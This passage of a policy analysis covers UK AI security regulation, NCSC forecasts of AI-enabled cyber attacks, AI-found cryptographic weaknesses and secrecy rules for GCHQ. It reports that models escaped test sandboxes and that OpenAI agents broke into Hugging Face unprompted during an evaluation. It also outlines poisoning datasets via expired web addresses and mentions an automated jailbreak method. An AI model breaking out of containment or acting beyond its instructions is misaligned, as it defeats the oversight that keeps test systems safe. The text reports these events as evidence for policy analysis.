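In April 2024 the NCSC also joined American and other allied agencies in signing more specialised advice for organisations deploying AI systems that somebody else had built. The advice was more useful to a company like the insurer than to a model developer, because it concentrated on securing the computers and networks around the model and controlling who could access the model.

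The agencies followed with advice on data security in May 2025. They recommended that organisations record where their data came from and use digital signatures to show that nobody had changed it without permission. They also described a cheap way to poison a large dataset. Many datasets are lists of web addresses, some of which expire. An attacker can buy an expired address and replace the original page or picture before a developer downloads it.

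The advice on AI agents has changed fastest. In May 2026 the NCSC and its Five Eyes partners told organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, and in August the NCSC published its own interim guidance. Heaton (2026) explains in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* that an organisation should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs. The NCSC distinguished three arrangements, with a human "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". Other safeguards have to be stronger when a person has less control over each action.

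This partly settles how tightly a firm should limit an AI system, which the 2023 guidelines left open. For example, an insurer would need much stronger controls if its AI assistant worked alone than if a clerk approved every reply.

The August guidance also showed that formal standards can lag behind events. ETSI published EN 304 223 about six months before the incidents in which models reached real computer systems during testing, so a company could comply fully with the standard and still have no adequate plan for an agent that escapes its sandbox. An interim web page can be updated within weeks of such incidents, but a formal standard has to be drafted, reviewed and voted on.

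### Awareness, adoption and fewer incidents

Much of the available British evidence is about awareness of risks, or about cyber security in general. People who know about a risk may not act on it, and acting on it does not always prevent attacks.

The Local Government Association (LGA), which represents councils, surveyed its sector about AI before the government published the Code. In the LGA's *Call for views on the cyber security of AI*, 81% of respondents identified cyber security as the greatest AI risk. Respondents also reported a lack of standards as a barrier to using AI. These responses suggest there was demand for something like the Code, but they do not show whether councils later changed what they bought or how they used it.

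*Government Launches Cyber Resilience Pledge, Claiming 60+ Signatories* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that by July 2026 more than 60 organisations had signed the government's voluntary pledge, including Marks & Spencer, Microsoft UK and Vodafone. The critics might have predicted these names, since they expect large companies with their own security teams to volunteer. But governments also tend to put famous names in launch announcements, so these three may not be typical of the full list. A promise about cyber security in general is also weak evidence of how a company builds AI.

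Cyber Essentials is a better test of the theory that voluntary rules spread through purchasing. It certifies that an organisation has five basic security controls, such as firewalls and timely security updates, and the government has long required it for some public contracts. The scheme was still growing in September 2026, according to DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026). But an organisation can hold the certificate without protecting its AI models against data poisoning or prompt injection.

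There is little public sign that large buyers now demand compliance with the AI Code or EN 304 223 in the same way. Certification bodies may become interested. The Polish research institute NASK hosts NCSC's slides, *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, on its certification website, but this is far from offering a working certificate. Nobody appears to have published an independent study of how many AI developers comply with the Code.

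More figures are available on cyber attacks, but they don't measure whether voluntary guidance changes how AI is built. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill*, which explains its planned cyber security law, reports that over 40% of UK businesses, or more than 600,000, experienced cyber attacks in 2024. The NCSC managed 429 incidents in the year to September 2025. Of these, 204 were nationally significant, more than double the previous year's number.

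This rise does not show that the 2023 guidelines failed. The figures cover attacks on every kind of computer system and are not broken down by whether victims' suppliers followed the guidelines. Attackers may also have become more active.

Genuine compliance can also fail to make an organisation resilient. Written evidence on the planned law, published by UK Parliament, described organisations that had comprehensive policies and certificates but still suffered long disruption after an attack. Many had never tested their recovery plans from beginning to end. This is a witness's account rather than a count of cases, but it is consistent with the weakness of an audit that examines documents and procedures more closely than results.

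Britain has somewhat better evidence about binding rules. Since 2018 the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations have required operators of essential services, such as electricity and water companies, to take appropriate security measures. A government review in 2020 found that the regulations were raising security standards, though unevenly across sectors. A second review in 2022 concluded that they were vital but needed updating. The government was reviewing its own policy, and higher standards may not have meant fewer successful attacks. But the reviews did find a change in practice, which nobody has yet shown for the AI Code.

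### What UK law requires

In early December 2026, no UK statute required AI developers to follow the Code or the ETSI standard. Developers do have some general duties. For example, data protection law requires companies to secure the personal data they handle, which can include training data and records of customers' conversations.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would update the NIS Regulations. By autumn 2026 it had reached its final stages. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December.

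The Bill would extend the regulations to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and businesses that control large amounts of electricity use by smart appliances. Regulators could also designate suppliers to essential services as critical. Organisations covered by the law would have to notify their regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours of discovering a serious incident, and send a fuller report within 72 hours. They would also have to report some attacks that had not yet disrupted a service, such as an intruder waiting inside a hospital's network.

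Martin points out that the Bill puts no security obligations on software developers as such. It covers AI mainly through the organisations that use it. A hospital that relied on an AI system to schedule operations would have to manage the risk, even if only the developer could fix the underlying fault. An AI company might come under the law if, for instance, it ran a large data centre or was designated a critical supplier, but not simply because it made a powerful model.

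Ministers considered going further as the incidents of 2026 accumulated. In August they floated a ban on essential services buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). By September they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*).

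On 12 October the AI minister told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own products. Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that ministers were considering how to strengthen the Bill, including by adding ways to report near misses and learn from AI incidents. A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI.

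Accounts of the amendment differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a limited measure to help the government understand AI cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and detailed rules to follow. Smith (2026) warns in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

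Both descriptions could be accurate, because investigators may need access to a foreign developer to find out why its model caused an incident. Even if Smith's reading is right, a power to inspect a company would not require the company to follow the Code. Most of the Bill's main duties will also take effect only once further regulations are made after it becomes law.

Liability could eventually have a larger effect on developers. In the October budget the government promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, is separately considering whether product liability law should cover software and AI. A developer that might have to pay for the damage from a poisoned model would have a strong reason to check its training data. Courts might then use the voluntary standard EN 304 223 to help decide whether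 the developer had taken reasonable care.

European law may affect British companies sooner. From December 2027, those that sell digital products in the EU will have to meet the main obligations of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Regulators will be able to fine the makers of insecure products up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### What would count as success

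To show that the guidance had worked, researchers would first need to find companies that changed their practice because of it. They could survey AI developers, but firms tend to give flattering answers, so dated records would be more reliable. If many developers began testing for prompt injection or publishing hashes soon after January 2025, and gave the Code or a customer's reference to it as the reason, that would be good evidence of adoption. The sample would have to include small companies as well as the large ones that helped to write the advice.

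Researchers would then need to test whether adoption made products safer. An independent team could send the same hostile emails to many AI assistants and compare the results by whether their makers followed the standard. Companies that follow standards may have been more careful to begin with, so the team should also test the same products before and after their makers adopted the standard. The government's pilots, in which AI looked for flaws in departments' systems, suggest some of this testing is now possible on a large scale.

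Incident reports could provide the last piece of evidence. If the new law leads organisations to report attacks and near misses involving AI, the NCSC could record whether the supplier had followed EN 304 223 and which safeguard had failed. The number of reported incidents would probably rise at first because more organisations would be reporting, so the NCSC would need to compare similar products that did and did not meet the standard. If those that met it suffered fewer serious breaches over several years, supporters of voluntary guidance would have a strong case. The case for legal duties would be much stronger if there was no difference, or if hardly any small developers had adopted the standard.

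## How well has the NCSC foreseen AI-driven attacks?

Security advice is most useful before attacks begin, so the NCSC has to judge what attackers will be able to do a year or two ahead. It has published forecasts about AI since January 2024, and by December 2026 events had tested several of them. The NCSC was mostly right about how criminals and hostile states would use AI, but less accurate about how soon models could attack without a skilled person's help.

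### How the NCSC writes an assessment

The NCSC's assessment team combines classified intelligence with information from industry, academic research and open sources, which intelligence analysts call all-source assessment. An analyst might have an intercepted conversation between criminals about a new tool, a security company's account of a break-in, and a paper that measures what a model can do. Each could mislead when read alone, so the team weighs them together.

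The team follows the government-wide standards set by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). The *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* tell analysts to distinguish judgements that rely on information from those that rely only on assumptions. Analysts must also express probability in fixed terms. The government guidance *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the approximate probability range for each term.

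| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% and up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts express probability in words because most intelligence judgements aren't based on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. But readers who don't know the scale can easily misunderstand them. An "unlikely" event has up to about a one in three chance, which is high enough for a hospital or a power company to prepare for it.

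Analysts can also rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, based on how sound the evidence and reasoning are and how quickly the subject is changing. An analyst might think an attack unlikely but have low confidence in that view, because one new AI model could change it. The NCSC's published AI assessments of 2024 and 2025 give probabilities without confidence ratings, so readers cannot tell which judgements it had least confidence in.

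### The January 2024 forecast

The NCSC's first assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, covered the following two years. Its main judgement was that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks. The increase would come from improvements to existing methods, with the largest improvements in social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access). Language models could already write convincing emails without the spelling mistakes that often reveal a fraud.

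The NCSC also estimated how much AI would help different attackers. Novices would gain most from better phishing emails, though from a low starting point. All attackers would get better at finding the valuable files among those they had stolen. The NCSC expected AI to give skilled attackers minimal help, and novices none, with lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others on the same network.

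The NCSC thought more advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025, because they would need expertise, money and good training data. For example, an attacker would need a large collection of effective malware to train a model to write malware that security filters would miss. The NCSC saw a realistic possibility that the most capable states had such collections.

The whole forecast assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, meaning AI advanced enough to transform society. The NCSC said this assumption needed regular review, since a breakthrough could greatly affect the development of malicious software. The NCSC was sensible to state the assumption, but it meant the forecast left out the kind of change that would matter most.

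The assessment also proposed a poor test of its own accuracy. It said that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. Attacks can increase for many other reasons, such as a war or a new criminal market for stolen passwords.

### The May 2025 forecast

Sixteen months later, the NCSC moved its attention from phishing to software flaws. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC judged it highly likely that the most significant development would come from AI that helps people find flaws and write code to exploit them.

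The NCSC was particularly worried about flaws that software makers had already disclosed. When a company releases a security update, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. The NCSC said that the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further.

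The NCSC expected defenders to benefit from AI too, but unequally. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, so it predicted a "digital divide" between systems that kept pace with attackers and a large number that did not.

The NCSC's boldest judgement was that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely to be developed by 2027, which on the government's probability scale means a 25% to 35% chance. It expected that skilled people would still have to take part, though they would automate some of the steps. In the same assessment, the NCSC said that "technical surprise is likely", which on that scale means more probable than not.

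### What happened in real attacks

In November 2025, six months after that forecast, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its model, Claude, to do most of the work in an espionage campaign. People still chose the targets and approved important steps. The campaign fits the NCSC's description of humans and machines working together, but Claude did more than one would expect from a forecast about automating "elements" of an attack.

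In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber security evaluation. It was one of several such cases that summer. The intrusion was real, but no criminal or hostile state was behind it. Both NCSC assessments had considered only people who use AI to attack, and neither mentioned that a model might break into a company without being told to.

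Criminals behaved more as the NCSC had expected. In 2025 it judged it highly likely that skilled criminals would concentrate on getting round the safeguards of available models and of AI tools sold to security testers. This forecast fitted the attackers the NCSC described in November 2026, who used testers' frameworks and illegally resold access to models. They also exploited known weaknesses, as the NCSC had predicted.

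The NCSC's incident figures are harder to interpret. According to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026), the agency received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks between September 2025 and August 2026, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. Supported cases fell by about a fifth, from 429 the previous year, and nationally significant cases fell by about 60%, from 204, while AI models were becoming much better at hacking.

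The NCSC may have changed how it classifies incidents, or the previous year may have been exceptional. The latest figures also end just before September 2026, when the NCSC said AI-assisted attacks began to rise. The figures don't disprove its forecasts, but they don't support the idea that AI had already caused a surge in serious attacks on Britain.

Separate figures for critical infrastructure are inconsistent. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting infrastructure and its suppliers in the 12 months to May 2026, about three-quarters of them linked to hostile states. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* attributes all 200 to hostile states and dates them to the first five months of 2026. Telecompaper's figure is easier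 to reconcile with a national total of 337 incidents in a year. Neither figure shows how many attackers used AI.

Most successful attacks still began in familiar ways. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations started through exploiting a public-facing application, phishing, misusing a valid account or exploiting a remote service. Attackers could have used AI for any of these, and the victim would often be unable to tell.

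### What happened only in tests

The evidence of highly capable automated attacks comes mainly from simulations. The strongest is from Zero Energy, AISI's hardened cyber range, and it undermines the NCSC's reasoning more than its forecasts. The NCSC had expected only a few states to be capable of the most advanced attacks, because these would require good training data and rare expertise. But companies' general-purpose models acquired much of that expertise and could apply it cheaply.

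It is less clear whether the forecast about full automation has failed. The NCSC wrote about the "development" of such attacks, which could mean building the capability or using it against a real victim. AISI's tests come close to demonstrating the capability, though without human defenders. There is no confirmed public case of such an attack on a real victim, and the forecast period runs to 2027, so the NCSC could still be right about real attacks.

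The table below compares the main forecasts with events up to early December 2026.

| Forecast | Probability | Events | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024: AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years | Almost certain | Nationally significant incidents more than doubled in the year to September 2025; AI's share is unknown | Plausible but unproven |
| January 2024: attackers will make more advanced use of AI before 2025 | Unlikely | No publicly known case | Correct on the public record |
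| May 2025: the most significant development will be AI that helps find and exploit flaws | Highly likely | AI found many flaws in 2026, and software makers issued patches at record rates | Correct |
| May 2025: AI will help attackers exploit known flaws, in less time | Almost certain | AI-assisted attacks on known weaknesses rose from September 2026; there is no published measure of the time taken | Probably correct |
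| May 2025: criminals will get round safeguards and misuse security testers' tools | Highly likely | Attackers used testers' frameworks and illegal resellers | Correct |
| May 2025: fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | Partly achieved in tests; no confirmed real attack | Undecided, but 25% to 35% now looks too low |
| November 2026: a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure will use AI-powered malware by 2028 | Highly likely | None yet | Too early to judge |

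The NCSC does well on this list partly because many of its forecasts were safe. Five of the six key judgements in the May 2025 assessment include the words "almost certainly". Predicting that AI would make some parts of hacking more efficient took little foresight, and because the NCSC set no threshold for frequency or intensity, almost any increase would count as a success. The NCSC deserves more credit for its judgement about software flaws, because it identified the central problem of 2026 almost a year before a model first completed one of AISI's simulated attacks.

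### The 2026 forecasts

The NCSC extended its forecasts to 2028 in its annual review, published on 3 November 2026. Besides the forecast about ransomware, the NCSC said China, Russia and other states were highly likely to "routinely" use AI in cyber operations by then. This looks cautious, since Anthropic had reported a Chinese campaign of this kind a year earlier, though a single campaign doesn't show that such use was already routine.

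The NCSC still thought attackers were more likely to use AI to improve and scale up existing techniques than to find completely new vulnerabilities, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, had made a similar prediction about old equipment in a lecture earlier that year. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC thought attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in legacy technology at scale by 2028.

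Four weeks after the review, the AISI results showed models doing original security research. Criminals have little reason to invent a technique while old ones still work, so the results don't contradict the NCSC's view. But they make it riskier to assume that attackers will keep to known flaws until 2028, particularly if open-weight models catch up in 2027.

### Preparing for the patch wave

The NCSC responded to the new models by telling organisations to expect many more security updates. Early in 2026, Horne wrote that frontier AI would make flaws easier, faster and cheaper to find and exploit. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* reports that he thought the long-term effect could still be positive if technology suppliers used the same tools.

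By May the agency was warning of a "patch wave", according to the OECD's *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026). Many products contain flaws that have gone unnoticed for years. When AI finds many of them at once, suppliers release many urgent updates, and every customer has to install them before attackers work out which flaws they fix.

The wave arrived within months. Martin reports that by November some large suppliers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than 1,000 in a month. In late October, governments and companies also had to work on urgent updates after AI helped find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. In theory, an attacker could have used the flaws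 to control a web server without a password.

This was one of the NCSC's better warnings, because it was specific and gave organisations some time to act. However, after a flaw is found and fixed, organisations still have to install the patch. The annual review found that even hackers linked to hostile states often got in because victims had not installed an existing patch in time.

Government bodies were using the same models on their own systems. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said in June that they were finding flaws that would previously have taken weeks or months to discover (Witts (2026), in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*). One project, DROMOS, began as a four-week pilot, which officials then extended to live government systems. Martin reports that the NCSC now plans a £70 million centre to look for weaknesses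 across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The government has also allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a network of defensive AI agents. The NCSC will supply its platform and threat intelligence, and security companies and open-source developers will build the agents.

In its review, the NCSC argued that defenders would keep a "structural advantage" because they own their systems and can monitor and change them. That sounds more optimistic than Dave Chismon's warning in September that attackers could use AI more freely, but both can be true. Only a company can redesign its network, but it may need months of approvals and testing first, while an intruder can try a new tool within hours.

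### Patching within hours

The NCSC's advice became more urgent on 1 December, after the AISI results. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC now regards any organisation's cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It told organisations to patch systems exposed to the internet "within hours (rather than days)" and to monitor them continuously.

The 2025 assessment implies that companies may need to install updates faster. If attackers need several days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw, a company that installs updates weekly is already exposed for part of the week. If AI cuts that to a few hours, even daily updates may be too slow.

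But an update can also break something. A hospital that installs one on a busy afternoon may lose access to its patient records, so IT departments normally test updates first. The NCSC therefore advised organisations to reduce the number of systems that need urgent updates, by removing internet access from anything that can work without it and putting many of the remaining systems behind a login or a private network. An old appointment server that nobody can scan, patch or monitor should go offline. Until it does, the hospital should assume that an intruder may already control it.

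For the rest of the network, the NCSC recommended passkeys or a second login check, tested backups, rehearsals for an attack and the removal of unsupported software. It acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

It said the tests did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some proportion of UK business networks, especially those that did not meet basic government standards. The phrase covers two levels on the official probability scale, ranging from about 40% to 75%. That may honestly reflect the uncertainty, but the scale uses fixed terms to prevent this kind of vagueness.

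### AI finds weaknesses in current cryptography

Two days later, the NCSC had to respond to a discovery that it had not mentioned in either of its earlier assessments. When a customer connects to a bank's website, cryptography keeps the messages private and helps prove that the site is genuine. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve some of them, so governments have been telling organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses problems that should be hard for quantum computers too.

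On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. This caused some confusion because Anthropic had published research two days earlier on a theoretical quantum attack against the new post-quantum standards. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse explained that the two were unrelated. He confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

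Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had told the US government before the public. They withheld their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards.

Official messages about the urgency differed. The NSA and two other US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) treated this as a disagreement within the US government and advised companies to upgrade anyway. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reported that the prime minister's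 office agreed with the NSA that the risk could be serious but was neither imminent nor pervasive.

Considering how long a secret must last makes the American statements easier to reconcile. A spy agency can record encrypted messages today and keep them until it can read them. That matters little for a card payment, but a great deal for the identity of an agent who will still be working in ten years.

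### The post-quantum timetable

The NCSC kept its timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030. Some organisations had argued that a quantum computer able to break encryption might never exist, but Whitehouse said the discovery had ended any suggestion that the dates were optional.

He also gave reasons not to be alarmed. About 70% of UK internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and people who use reputable online services and automatic updates will get it without doing anything. He expected the threat to remain a matter for national security agencies and did not think criminals would be able to exploit it.

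Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless brought their own move forward to the first half of 2027, at least three and a half years before the NCSC's deadline. They know more than almost anyone about the weaknesses, so their haste is some evidence that 2030 is too late for organisations with long-lasting secrets. But they are young companies with modern software. An electricity network may have thousands of devices that engineers must visit to update, and a rushed change could itself cause failures.

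The same day, the NCSC published advice on cryptographic agility, the ability to replace one algorithm with another without rebuilding the whole system. *Cryptographic agility* (2026) said that cryptography was "developing more quickly than we are used to". Agility is a sensible precaution because AI may find further weaknesses, and a company that has just replaced one algorithm might then have to replace the new one too.

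The earlier assessments covered intrusion into computer systems, so cryptography was arguably outside their scope. Still, apart from a general warning about surprise, the 2025 assessment gave readers no reason to expect AI to threaten encryption within 20 months.

### Did intelligence improve the forecasts?

The cryptography case shows one clear benefit of the NCSC's position, but it is not evidence that the NCSC predicted the discovery. Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so it could confirm the threat and correct a public misunderstanding. A civilian body might not have received the details.

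Some of the forecasts probably benefited from intelligence. An outsider could hardly have judged whether hostile states had enough malicious software to train a model. Intelligence may also have informed the NCSC's view, reported by Constantin, that China is the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure and is highly likely to intend to do so.

Most of the NCSC's judgements that people can now check did not need secret sources. By January 2024 anyone could ask a chatbot to write a convincing email, and security companies were already reporting that attackers exploited new flaws within days. The NCSC had the most difficulty predicting how the models would progress. AI companies had the best information about that, and intercepted communications between foreign hackers would have been a poor substitute.

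In May 2025, models had barely begun to complete AISI's expert-level hacking challenges, so public test scores could also have misled forecasters into thinking that full automation was unlikely by 2027.

A fair comparison would put the same precise questions to the NCSC and to public forecasters on the same day. Researchers could then compare their Brier scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Researchers would need dozens of forecasts to judge skill, and the NCSC has published only a few that are precise enough to score.

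The published assessments do not show which judgements came from classified sources. The NCSC may have given ministers sharper or earlier warnings in private, and some of those warnings may have helped prevent attacks that would have confirmed its forecasts. It may also have missed intrusions that nobody has yet discovered. On the public record, its forecasts were competent and sometimes useful, but there is no good evidence that access to classified sources made them more accurate than a careful outsider's.

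## What secrecy gains and what it costs

Nobody outside government can check whether classified sources improved the NCSC's forecasts, because those sources and any private warnings based on them are secret. LASR has the same problem, since a minister has said that most of its work will be classified. AISI publishes far more but also withholds some results.

### What secrecy protects

Intelligence agencies keep secrets mainly to protect their sources. If GCHQ announced that a hostile state was collecting malicious software to train an AI model, officials in that state might work out how GCHQ knew. GCHQ would then lose the source and any later warnings from it.

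Allies also share more with an agency that can keep a secret. American officials told the NCSC through classified channels about the weaknesses AI had found in cryptography, and they might not do so again if the details leaked. *Section 24*, by the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the law on access to official information, describes a 2011 case about a British report on a visit to an American uranium facility. A tribunal found that releasing the report could undermine Britain's security, partly because the United States might withdraw its cooperation.

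Similarly, a company that reports a break-in to the NCSC does not want its customers to read about the incident before it has fixed the flaw.

Secrecy can also slow the spread of attack methods, which matters more when a flaw has no complete fix. In February 2026 AISI published an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards on many different requests. The method worked against the best-defended systems. Developers can use it to test their own models, but criminals can also read about it, so an intelligence agency might well have kept it secret.

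### What outsiders lose

The main argument against secrecy is that outsiders cannot tell whether LASR's classified projects are any good, whether they repeat what a university has already done, or whether the money would achieve more elsewhere. Review matters a great deal in this field because a defence often looks strong until other researchers attack it, and far fewer researchers will attack a classified one.

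Safety researchers also cannot build on results they never see. In October 2025 AISI described work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that data poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed. Any developer could then reconsider how it checks its training data. If a classified team had found this, most developers would have kept the old assumption. The Turing Institute is a LASR partner, though it is unclear whether LASR paid for any of this work.

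The two cases are partly about different information. An intercepted message needs protection, and a working attack might too. It is harder to see how a list of LASR's project titles or its total annual spending would help an attacker, but disclosure law does not always distinguish between these kinds of information.

### The disclosure rules

Under the *Freedom of Information Act 2000*, anyone can ask a public authority whether it holds certain information and ask to see it. The Act does not apply to GCHQ. According to a European Court of Human Rights text reproduced by Lexploria, GCHQ told a requester by email that it was "not obliged to comply". The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so the public has no right under the Act to see its records.

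Section 23 extends this protection to copies that other authorities hold. It exempts any information that GCHQ supplied, directly or indirectly, and any information that "relates to" GCHQ. The same rule covers MI5, MI6 and 13 other past and present bodies. These include the parliamentary committee and the judicial commissioners who oversee the agencies, so a request about how well that oversight works can also fail.

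An authority that relies on section 23 does not have to show that disclosure would cause harm. The exemption covers even GCHQ's public posts on Twitter. The authority also does not normally have to weigh the public interest until a record is more than 20 years old and in the National Archives. LASR's earliest papers will reach that age in the mid-2040s.

According to the ICO's *Section 23*, "relates to" covers indirect connections, but an authority should try to separate out any information whose link to a security body is too remote. One tribunal considered the attorney general's advice on a drone strike that killed two British citizens in Syria, and found that some of the legal analysis fell outside section 23 and could stand alone. The requesters still did not get that analysis, because other exemptions applied.

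An authority can also refuse to say whether it holds the information. For example, someone asked the Cabinet Office about newspaper reports that a GCHQ team working there was advising the prime minister on threats connected with Covid-19. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2022) allowed the Cabinet Office to neither confirm nor deny that it held any information. In *Cabinet Office (Central Government)* (2018), the ICO also let the department withhold its guidelines on answering information requests about cyber attacks.

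Section 24 is the general exemption for national security, and it covers only information that section 23 does not. It is harder to use than section 23 because the authority must show that withholding the information is reasonably necessary to protect national security, and then that the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The possible damage counts heavily in that second step. For example, a tribunal ruled that the government's instructions to airports on searching passengers could stay secret because a successful attack on an aircraft would be so serious, even if the risk that disclosure would help one was low.

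Officials sometimes release information they first withheld under section 24. The ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) concerns a request to DSIT for information about the 2024 general election. DSIT at first refused on national security grounds, then released some of it while the ICO was investigating. The ICO did not uphold the complaint about the exemption.

### One record, three requests

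Suppose that in early 2026, while DSIT still existed, a citizen wanted the record of a LASR project on detecting tampered AI models. The record contains the size of the grant, a paragraph by GCHQ on why the subject matters, and a summary of early results by the university doing the research. GCHQ, DSIT and the university each have a copy, and the citizen writes to all three.

GCHQ can decline a request without searching for the record, giving a reason under the Act or saying whether the project exists, and the citizen cannot appeal to the ICO.

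DSIT has to deal with the request properly. It can withhold GCHQ's paragraph under section 23 without showing any harm, and it could argue that the whole record relates to GCHQ because GCHQ is a LASR partner. But the ICO would expect DSIT to consider separating the grant and the results from the rest. If the results fell outside section 23, DSIT could withhold them under section 24 only if it showed, for example, that releasing them would help an attacker hide tampering, and then weighed the public interest. It might also refuse to confirm that it holds the record, though this would look strange if LASR had already announced the project.

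The university is also a public authority, so it can use section 23 to withhold GCHQ's paragraph, as DSIT can. It would find it harder to withhold its own results, which may be connected with GCHQ only because the agency belongs to the partnership that paid for them. To persuade the ICO without showing it the record, an authority needs an explanation from a senior person who regularly handles information about the security bodies, and few universities are likely to have such a person. If a company had contributed to the project, the university might instead argue that disclosure would damage that company's commercial interests.

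These exemptions remove the duty to release information but do not forbid its release. If GCHQ's paragraph is classified, official secrets law or the research contract will normally prevent DSIT and the university from releasing it. The results may not be restricted in this way. If so, the researchers could publish them in a journal while the university was still arguing that it need not disclose them.

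Since DSIT's break-up, the citizen would write to the Foreign Office about LASR, which it leads, or to the Cabinet Office for anything AISI holds. The same rules apply to both departments, and they make AISI less open when it works with the NCSC, because the NCSC's comments on the design of a cyber range, for instance, would come under section 23.

Outsiders can still find out much more about an ordinary department than about GCHQ. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reports that a consultancy used the Act to discover that DSIT had run no trials under its agreement with OpenAI in more than seven months. Nobody could have forced GCHQ to disclose something similar.

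### The pooled budget and the committee

GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 receive their money through a shared fund, the Single Intelligence Account. As cabinet secretary, Chris Wormald wrote in the *Security and Intelligence Agencies Financial Statement 2024-25* (2025) that the government manages this account differently from its others. The prime minister answers to Parliament for matters that affect the agencies collectively. A total for all three agencies does not show how much GCHQ spends on the NCSC or how much the NCSC spends on AI.

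This also makes LASR's full cost uncertain. The two grants that ministers announced, £15.22 million in all, came from outside the account. If GCHQ also has its own staff working on LASR, their salaries probably come from the pooled money, and the full cost would be higher than the grants. AISI's spending is easier to follow because DSIT published the institute's budget and advertised some of its contracts, such as *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*.

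Parliament oversees this secret work through the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers who can examine the intelligence agencies' policies, spending, administration and operations. The committee chooses its own subjects, so it could look into GCHQ's part in LASR. In the committee's *Press Notice* (2025), its chair, Lord Beamish, called it the only body able to scrutinise the intelligence community. Judges also inspect some of GCHQ's work, but the committee has a much broader remit.

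The prime minister checks the Intelligence and Security Committee's findings before the public sees them. When the committee finished its report on Iran, for example, it sent the text to Downing Street and asked for a reply within ten days (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2025). The prime minister had to consider whether publication would harm the agencies' work.

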